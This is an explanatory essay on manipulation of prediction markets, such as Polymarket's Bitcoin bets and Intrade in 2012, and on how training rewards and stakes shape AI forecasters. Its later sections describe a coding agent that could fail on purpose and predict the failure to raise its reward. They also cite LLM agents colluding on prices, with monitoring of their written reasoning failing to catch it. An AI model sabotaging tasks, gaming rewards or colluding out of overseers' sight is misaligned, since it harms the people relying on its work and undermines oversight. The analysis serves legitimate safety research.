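In periods when late orders pushed the price up, the suspected manipulators ended with about 8,800 more "up" shares than "down" shares. A $1.7 million order that lost 0.1%, or $1,700, would be worth placing if it raised the chance of "up" by more than 19 percentage points. The figures in the table suggest this was often possible.

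Hedging is the most plausible innocent explanation for the late Bitcoin orders, but it doesn't fit the evidence. A market maker who has sold "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, so he might buy Bitcoin to protect himself and move its price by accident. But when the last ten seconds began, market makers as a group were short only about 1,350 "up" shares and could lose at most about $1,400, far too little to require a $1.7 million order as a hedge. Their exposure had also built up steadily, while almost all the Bitcoin orders came at the end. The suspected manipulators can't have been hedging either, because they owned "up" shares and would have had to sell Bitcoin to protect themselves.

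### Raising the cost of tampering

Even before Polymarket changed its rule, large late orders were most common when Bitcoin's price was cheap to move. About 44% of the manipulated periods fell on weekends, compared with 27% of normal ones, and more than half of the manipulated periods fell during the quiet overnight hours in Europe and the United States.

The length of the bet mattered too. Polymarket's fifteen-minute bet, which had the same settlement rule, raised late order flow by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal afterwards. If price changes are random, Bitcoin typically moves about 1.7 times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the winner. However, Dai and colleagues measured the fifteen-minute bet before the five-minute one began, when fewer people may have thought of the strategy. After the five-minute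 launch, they found larger reversals when both bets settled at the same moment. One push could then win two bets, which fits the worked model, where profits from several markets on the same event add up.

From 14 August 2026, Polymarket settled the five-minute bet on the average price over 60 seconds instead of a single reading, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds moved the result only one sixth as far. Dai and colleagues compared 79 days under the new rule with the 79 days before the change began.

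| | Single price, February–April | Single price, May–August | 60-second average, August–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in late order flow over the 2025 baseline | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Periods with very large late orders | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Wins for an underdog at 10 cents or less, when those orders favoured it | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same underdog's wins in normal periods | 1% | 0.7% | 2% |
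| Profit of suspected manipulators in manipulated periods | $8.2 million (821 wallets) | $7.4 million (921 wallets) | $8,000 (the same 921 wallets) |

The fall from $7.4 million to $8,000 exaggerates the effect, since wallets chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse later under any rule. The fall in large late orders doesn't have this problem. If traders had placed all these orders for reasons unrelated to manipulation, Polymarket's settlement rule should not have affected their number. But very large late orders still occurred in 6% of periods when they no longer paid, so many of the orders that Dai and colleagues had labelled as manipulation may have been ordinary trades.

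The new rule kept the $1 payout but raised the cost of changing the result. If Bitcoin's price rises in proportion to the size of an order, a trader who acts only in the last ten seconds must now move the price six times as far, which takes an order six times as large. She then loses about 36 times as much on the Bitcoin. She could instead hold a smaller price change for the whole minute, but other traders would have longer to sell against her. Dai and colleagues found little sign that anyone used this strategy. Some order flow moved to earlier in the final minute, but this earlier flow was no heavier when the bet was close.

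The average amount traded on each bet also fell at the same time, from about $35,600 to $22,600. Bloomberg had reported the first version of the study in July, which may have made some tamperers worry about being identified. Neither seems large enough to explain why the profits nearly disappeared, and the timing of the remaining orders fits the higher cost well. In the worked model's terms, Polymarket made the bet safer by raising c, the cost of forcing an outcome, so it did not have to reduce what traders could win.

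### Why sabotage for profit seems rare

Hanson has long argued that people almost never sabotage things to win a bet. The closest case he could find for his chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's book involved Roger Duronio, a well-paid employee of the financial firm PaineWebber. In 2002, Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would pay him if the company's share price fell. He then set off a destructive program on a thousand of its computers, causing $3 million of damage. But backup systems prevented any loss of data, the share price did not fall, and the authorities soon caught him.

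The post on Overcoming Bias also describes a 2010 case in which someone bet against a European company's shares and then poisoned its chief executive, who survived. The authorities caught the poisoner. The US commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks looked for people who had traded on advance knowledge of them and found none.

Hanson's explanation is that a saboteur needs both access and money, and the need for secrecy keeps people with access from finding people with money. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so a single act of sabotage may not produce a profit. An investor could spread the risk over many acts, but he would have to recruit many saboteurs, any of whom might report him. Hanson also expects less sabotage in prediction markets than in stock markets, except for events that are much easier to influence than the value of a company.

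The five-minute Bitcoin bet fits that exception. Although the bet was small, changing its result also cost little, and one person could make both trades from a desk, without access to a building or help from an employee. A new bet opened 288 times a day, so a tamperer did not need to succeed every time. The suspected manipulators as a group lost money in 38% of the manipulated periods.

Some events are even easier to control. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes a case against George Santos, a former US congressman who traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. He traded on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, he also tried to move the price in his favour by posting misleading statements about his plans. The CFTC's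 order concerned the posts, but Santos could also have determined the outcome by choosing whether to attend.

Santos had to give up $17,569.98 and pay a penalty of $17,500, and the CFTC banned him from trading for three years. If the first figure was his whole profit, the penalty about equalled it, so someone who cared only about money would profit on average if the chance of being caught was below about 50%. Macey and Enriques mention another event that took almost no effort to change. During an earnings call, the head of a cryptocurrency exchange read out the whole list of words that people had bet he would use.

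### What known cases leave out

Duronio and the poisoner are in Hanson's list because they were caught. If a tester delayed a release to win a bet and colleagues blamed an ordinary bug, nobody would know to list the case. Hanson's cases therefore show that sabotage sometimes happens and sometimes fails, but not how often it succeeds.

Counts of investigations have a similar limitation. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reported that at least two of the cases had gone to the CFTC. The number of cases depends on how hard Polymarket looks as well as on how much abuse there is, and it combines manipulation with insider trading. The head of Polymarket's investigations team told NPR that the team had never worked on a case where it couldn't potentially identify the people involved, but that leaves out cases the team never noticed. Kalshi said it had blocked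 dozens of campaign workers from betting on elections, but at least one told NPR that they had got around the block.

Suspicious trades can also be innocent. Macey and Enriques point out that trading records may show that someone had an advantage, but not where it came from. To detect outcome tampering, an investigator also needs to know what would have happened without it. Dai and colleagues could estimate this because they had thousands of nearly identical bets, a period before the bets existed and a sudden change in the rule. A company that runs one market on one deadline has no comparable evidence.

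### A trader who held a price in place

Price manipulation is easier to study, because investigators can compare prices across markets. Rhode and Strumpf placed experimental bets on the 2000 election, which soon lost their effect, and also examined about a century of election betting. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) describes the historical attempts to manipulate these prices as futile. Macey and Enriques likewise describe price changes that were rapidly corrected. In 2006, Hanson knew of only one apparently successful attempt to manipulate a speculative market.

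Rothschild and Sethi found a more persistent case in the 2012 US presidential election. They had a record of every trade in the main market on Intrade, an Irish exchange, with accounts identified only by number. One trader repeatedly bet on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and eventually lost almost $6.9 million. Over the last two weeks, this trader supplied about a third of all the money bet on Romney.

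On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at between 70 and 71% of their face value. Anyone who wanted to push the price higher had to buy all of these first. The price hardly moved for hours, while Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange. In 90 minutes that evening, the large trader spent more than $375,000 to hold the price. The trader stopped at about 9 p.m. Eastern time, when polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state still voting. Intrade's price then quickly jumped to match Betfair's.

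Other traders had a clear reason to correct the price but could not easily do so. At one point, the Obama contracts on offer at around 70% would have cost more than $100,000 to buy, and traders could not transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. Traders who wanted to profit from the price gap with Betfair also needed deposits on both exchanges and had to deal in two currencies.

Rothschild and Sethi could not prove what the trader wanted. Someone who sincerely believed in Romney's chances could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, although Betfair was harder for Americans to use. The trader might have been insuring other investments against a Romney defeat, but American share prices did not respond to the campaign in a way that would have made this insurance work. They think the trader more plausibly wanted to make Romney's chances look better, to help with donations, morale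 or turnout. They doubt that this succeeded, because people could see that Intrade's prices differed from Betfair's.

The $6.9 million loss also overstates what the trader should have expected to pay for the false price. The trader's contracts had a total face value of about $20.6 million, and Intrade's price was typically 5 to 10 percentage points away from Betfair's in the last few months. If Betfair's price was right, the expected loss was only about $1 million to $2 million. The trader lost the rest on a gamble that would have paid off if Romney had won. Campaign spending in that election exceeded $2.6 billion, so a rich supporter might have thought either the expected or the actual loss worth paying.

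Intrade was the busiest election exchange that year, with more than $230 million in bets, but its size did not deter this trader. Its forecasts were still about as good as sophisticated polling averages. A market that does well over a whole campaign may nevertheless mislead someone who reads its forecast on one particular evening.

### Limits on what people can bet

A limit on bets could have stopped this trader. If Intrade had limited each account to $850 in total, the amount of PredictIt's 2024 limit, a trader would have needed about 8,100 accounts to risk $6.9 million, more than the 6,300 that traded in the whole market.

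Small stakes can produce useful forecasts. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa started as a teaching tool, limit traders to $500. Hahn and Tetlock reported in 2006 that these markets had been more accurate than pollsters more than 75% of the time over the previous four elections. Election traders can learn a lot from free polls and news, though, so they may not need a large reward to do research. A limit also does not stop people from betting on inside information. NPR reported in May 2026 that campaign staff made thousands of dollars by betting with private polling data on sites including PredictIt.

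These limits mainly protect the price. A presidential election is so hard to fix that a $500 limit isn't needed to stop traders from fixing one for the winnings. A single baseball pitch is much easier to fix. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that other people could win bets on them. Pitchers often miss the strike zone by accident, so a pitcher who misses on purpose gives up very little and is hard to catch.

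The league then announced that its authorised sportsbooks would limit bets on individual pitches to $200 and exclude them from parlays, which combine several bets for a larger payout. If a pitcher wanted $5,000 to throw one bad pitch, and a winning $200 bet made a profit of $200, the bettors would need 25 winning bets just to cover the bribe. They could place them through different sportsbooks or friends, but each extra account or person would make the scheme easier to notice. The limit is much less effective against a pitcher who would throw the bad pitch as a favour.

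Limits on accounts would be weaker still on Polymarket's international site, where people can trade without giving their names. Dai and colleagues mention position limits as a possible remedy for the Bitcoin bets, but they can't tell from their data whether several wallets belong to one person. Averaging the price works however many wallets a tamperer has, because moving Bitcoin's price costs the same.

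Macey and Enriques would go further and keep many such bets off the market. They compare these bets to life insurance on a stranger, which British law has treated as void since 1774 and which American courts objected to because the buyer gains if the stranger dies early. They would presume against listing a bet on something that one person or a small group can control, but would allow it if safeguards such as position limits removed the danger, or if the stakes were very low. They would still allow bets on who wins a baseball game, because dozens of players affect the result.

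They argue that this would sacrifice little useful forecasting, which is probably true for single pitches and a politician's attendance but less true for a company's deadline. The few people who can delay a project often know most about whether it will be late, so a company that refused to run the market would lose the information it wanted to buy.

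## Tests and training of AI forecasters: do they respond to stakes?

The traders in the previous sections had a stake because they wanted money. An AI forecaster can have one in three ways. A developer can use its forecasting score to train it, someone can promise it points or imaginary coins in a prompt, or an operator can give it an account and let it trade with real money. Any of these stakes is easy to increase, but a larger number doesn't always give the AI a stronger incentive.

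### Multiplying a training reward by ten

Many recent forecasting studies train large language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, each ending in a forecast. The training program scores each forecast against the outcome, subtracts the group's average score, and adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely. The original version of GRPO also standardises the scores by dividing each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of their spread.

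Suppose the model makes four forecasts of an event that then occurs. The reward is the negative Brier score, which is minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | −1.50 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| 60% | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.26 | 1.14 |

If the developer multiplies every reward by ten, the second and third columns become ten times larger. The standard deviation also rises, from 0.227 to 2.27, so the last column stays the same and the model receives the same training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cancellation is general, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the program adds to avoid dividing by zero. The constant matters only when all the scores are nearly equal.

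Without standardisation, the differences that drive training do become ten times larger, but this may still have little effect. Ye and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each correction to the model by the typical size of recent ones, so most of a constant factor cancels there too.

Standardisation also distorts the forecasts. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and the model forecasts 10% half of the time and 30% the other half. The higher forecast scores 0.32 more if the event occurs, and the lower one scores 0.08 more if it doesn't. The first gap is four times as large but arises a quarter as often, so without standardisation the two cancel and the forecasts stay centred on 20%. Standardisation makes the gaps equal, so the more common outcome has more influence and training pushes the forecasts down. By Ye and colleagues' formula for large groups, training then favours a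 forecast of 5.9%, and once the forecasts centre on 5.9%, it favours about 1.5%.

Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without standardising rewards. Standardisation made the forecasts too extreme, and they scored worse under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A developer who standardises rewards to make their size irrelevant therefore also changes the shape of the scoring rule, so the rule no longer rewards honest forecasts.

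### When the factor of ten matters

Increasing the forecasting reward has more effect if another term in the training objective stays fixed. Developers often include such a term, a penalty for departing from the original model, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' answers. Suppose the original model is equally likely to report 20% and 50% when the true chance is 20%. The honest report scores 0.09 more on average. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the model maximises reward minus penalty by reporting 20% about 71% of the time. Multiplying the forecasting reward by ten raises this to 99.99%. But if the program standardises the rewards before applying the penalty, multiplying them by ten has no effect.

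In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out both standardisation and this penalty. They wanted the scoring rule alone to determine what the model learned, and the penalty would have traded forecast quality for similarity to the original model.

The size of the forecasting reward also matters when the model earns rewards for other things. For example, a developer might train a coding agent to finish a task and to predict whether it will succeed. The agent earns 1 point for finishing, minus w times the squared error of its prediction. If it has a 60% chance of finishing, an honest attempt earns 0.6 − 0.24w on average. It can also fail on purpose and predict 0%, which earns zero.

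At w = 1, an honest attempt is worth 0.36, more than sabotage. Once w exceeds 2.5, the agent does better by failing on purpose, and at w = 10 an honest attempt is worth −1.8. The point for finishing works like the success bonus that protects a company's scoring rule. It rules out this kind of sabotage, whatever the chance of success, as long as w is no more than 1. A developer could therefore create a reason to tamper by raising w, without spending any money.

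Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a related but harmless problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. Their model answers open-ended questions about the future and states its confidence in each answer. Under a Brier-type reward alone, it could safely answer "Unknown" with low confidence. When they added a point for a correct answer, the model said "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its accuracy improved. This shows that the balance between rewards changes behaviour, although they compared different combinations of rewards rather than gradually increasing the weight on one.

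### What training on forecasts has achieved

Researchers have taken most of their training questions from Polymarket or news articles. The earliest of these studies, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), trained models on pairs of their own forecasts, always preferring the one closer to the outcome. Only the ranking of the two forecasts matters, so the size of the reward has no effect. This method also encourages false certainty. If the true chance is 20%, then 80% of the time a forecast of 0% is closer to the outcome than an honest forecast of 20%.

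*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward, and several later studies did the same. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that one model trained on proper scores matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often events occurred.

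| Study | Training questions | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves* | Resolved Polymarket questions | Preference for the closer forecast | Accuracy up 7–10% in two 14-billion-parameter models |
| Chandak and colleagues | Tens of thousands of questions made from news | Correct answer plus Brier-type score | Better accuracy than with the Brier-type score alone |
| Turtel and colleagues | 7,076 questions made from news | Five proper scoring rules, one at a time | Brier score fell from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173 |
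| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates | Negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted output | Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

Lower Brier scores are better, but the last two rows use different scales. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their worst score is 2 instead of 1.

Training improved both their model's research and the probabilities it reported. To separate the two effects, they gave the same language-model readers the articles the model had found before training and those it had found after. Every reader forecast better from the articles found after training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model used the evidence.

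A reward may not improve a model's research if the model does no research during training. Ye and colleagues also trained the same base model by Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the articles in advance. When that model had to find articles itself, it made an average of 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score on the Polymarket events got worse.

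Turtel and colleagues' comparison shows that the shape of a reward can matter in practice even when every rule is proper. Of the five models they trained, the one whose rule concentrates rewards near 50% had the worst Brier score and calibration, on test questions where the event occurred 28.5% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues had warned that an AI might predict poorly at probabilities where the stakes are low.

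The comparison is only suggestive, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one model on most of the rules. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward's shape from that of its size, because the logarithmic reward could vary by almost 7 points and the Brier reward by only 1, while the learning rate was the same for both.

### Old questions and live ones

A model that trains on resolved questions, such as whether a candidate won last month's election, can't gain reward by tampering with outcomes, because they are already fixed. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that outcomes don't depend on the forecaster's behaviour when they prove that their reward favours accurate forecasts, much as McCarthy did in his 1956 paper. These studies therefore show that training can improve forecasts, but they can't show whether a model would tamper if it had the chance.

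*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on live questions. Each evening, the system issued about 500 questions expected to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would be 84–85°F. The models searched the web and made forecasts. The following evening, the training program looked up the outcomes, rewarded each forecast with its negative Brier score and updated the models. It discarded roughly a third of the questions because it couldn't find an outcome in time. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

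These models could only search the web, so they had no practical way to change the temperature in Dallas. But with a live question, someone has time to act between the forecast and the outcome. If an operator publishes a model's forecasts, or lets the model send messages or write code, some of its outputs may affect the events that determine its reward.

GRPO may reduce this danger in some cases. Han and colleagues' models made four attempts at each question, all scored against the same real outcome. If one attempt made the event easier to predict, all four scores could rise, but GRPO would remove the shared gain by subtracting the average score. Hudson's zero-sum scoring works the same way. However, an attempt that forecast 90% while the others forecast 50% would still gain from making the event happen.

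The protection disappears if each attempt has its own outcome, as when several copies of a coding agent work on separate copies of a task. If an agent then fails an attempt on purpose and predicts the failure, that attempt can score above the group's average. This follows from how GRPO calculates rewards, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

### Systems that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem before current language models existed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a recommendation system that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by learning about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. An incentive is "hidden" if the system behaves as though it were absent, and changing the training method can reveal it.

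In small simulated environments, they found that the incentive could emerge when they added an outer training loop that copied the most successful learners. Regularly moving learners between environments reduced the problem, because a learner then no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

Hudson's simulated predictors, described earlier, also learned to steer a decision maker, but he deliberately rewarded them for this. The two experiments show that learning systems can exploit their influence when training rewards it, but not how often a language model trained only on resolved questions would look for such influence, or whether a larger reward would make this more likely.

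*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports that the existence of an AI prediction about a person's choice can change how that person reasons about it. The effect persisted even after participants repeatedly saw that the prediction didn't match what they had chosen, and it was stronger when the predictions came from a human expert. A published AI forecast could therefore influence the outcome it predicts through people's reactions, even if the model never tried to influence anyone.

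### Coins promised in a prompt

A developer can also describe a reward without using it in training. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three language models to predict whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, the models were asked for accurate predictions. In the betting runs, each model started with a million imaginary coins and had to stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. It won its stake if it was right and lost it if it was wrong.

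The models were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without them, but each condition had only nine runs and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .089). Over the four rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points with bets and 2.9 without them. That difference was statistically significant, but the runs with bets had started about 4 points lower, which left more room for improvement.

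The size of a bet was a good sign of how reliable the prediction was:

| Bet, in coins | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

The models chose these amounts themselves, so the table shows that they bet more on predictions that were easier to get right, but not that betting more made them more accurate. Safe bets were easy to find because four of the six models they were judging answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.

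The two prompts also described the model differently, as "a careful forecaster" in the control prompt and "an expert gambler" in the betting prompt. Todasco acknowledges that he did little to convince the models that the coins mattered. He also didn't offer them a reward for false predictions, and they couldn't change the answers they were betting on. To learn whether the size of a promised reward affects honesty, an experimenter would have to set the amount, vary it while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and give the model something to gain by lying.

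### Real money in a trading account

In early 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi and told them to maximise profit (*Prediction Arena*, 2026). The models could search the web, take notes and trade without human approval. After 57 days, they had lost between 16% and 31%. For the last month they also traded on Polymarket, where they lost only 1.1% on average, though one model made no trades there. Newer models may do better.

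In Arora and Malpani's *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), agents trade against recordings of past Kalshi markets. Tests of three agents, one of them a small language model, illustrated that naive trading can do badly because of fees and losing bets. Even a skilled forecaster may not profit, because a trader must know something that the price doesn't already reflect. Even after training, Ye and colleagues' model was less accurate than Polymarket's prices.

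Neither study tested manipulation. The recorded markets can't react to an agent's trades. Zhang and colleagues say their agents' positions were too small to move live prices materially, and the agents had no tools for affecting events. All the agents also started with the same amount, so we can't tell from these results how a larger stake would change their behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues did set a position limit, which let an agent spend at most 15% of its account on one market. As with Hanson's employee, this capped spending but not winnings, since $1,500 of shares bought at 10 cents each could pay $15,000. The lack of a cap on winnings mattered little in a restricted experiment, but it would matter if the agent could influence the event.

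It is also unclear whether real dollars matter more to a model than imaginary coins, because in both cases the model reads its balance in a prompt. The real money belongs to the operator, who has a reason to want a profit and may keep the agents that make one and discard the rest. If tampering were profitable, this selection could favour it even if no individual model had learned from its winnings.

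### Evidence about manipulation and collusion

AI traders with accurate information could help correct a false price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as they replaced the random traders.

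Every bettor in Smart and colleagues' simulation, including the rich trader, follows fixed rules, so the simulation can't show whether a language model would choose to distort prices.

There is more evidence of collusion, although mainly from markets for goods. In pilot runs for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the language model GPT-6-Luna set prices for two competing firms. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. In three of five markets, the firms settled on prices well above the competitive level and close enough to the monopoly price to count as collusion. In the other two, they charged more than the monopoly price.

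The same project tried an auction that Agrawal and colleagues designed for *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). All five sellers asked the same price every hour. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion here, because each seller could sell only one lot an hour and would gain nothing by undercutting the others.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reviews studies of collusion between AI agents. Some found collusion in pricing and auctions, and one found that monitoring the models' written reasoning failed to detect it. Another found less collusion when the agents differed from each other. A sponsor who uses Hudson's scoring might therefore be safer with different models than with copies of one model.

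However, sellers can all earn more by keeping prices high, whereas Hudson's predictors can gain by colluding only if they have an outside interest. Traders who can affect the outcome of a subsidised market have a more direct motive, as in Chakraborty and Das's voting game.

### What the evidence measures

The links from stakes to AI behaviour have very different kinds of support:

| Possible effect | Support |
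|---|---|
| Multiplying a standardised training reward changes nothing | Algebra, in Ye and colleagues |
| Standardising rewards makes forecasts too extreme | Measured by Ye and colleagues |
| The mix of training rewards changes a model's answers | Measured by Chandak and colleagues |
| Imaginary bets improve accuracy | Tested by Todasco, with an inconclusive result |
| A larger promised reward makes a model more honest | Inferred from theory |
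| A larger market subsidy stops an AI trader from distorting the price | Inferred from theory; experiments with people give indirect support |
| Larger possible winnings lead an AI trader to tamper with the event | Inferred from theory and from human traders |

A sponsor needs the last two inferences to set b for AI traders. In the worked market, the upper limit on b came from c, the cost of forcing a delay, which included the tester's risk of losing her job. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, and delaying a release may take it only a few lines of code. Its c depends on its training, the access its operator gives it, and what the operator would lose if someone discovered the tampering, so the sponsor can't estimate it from the experiments with human traders.
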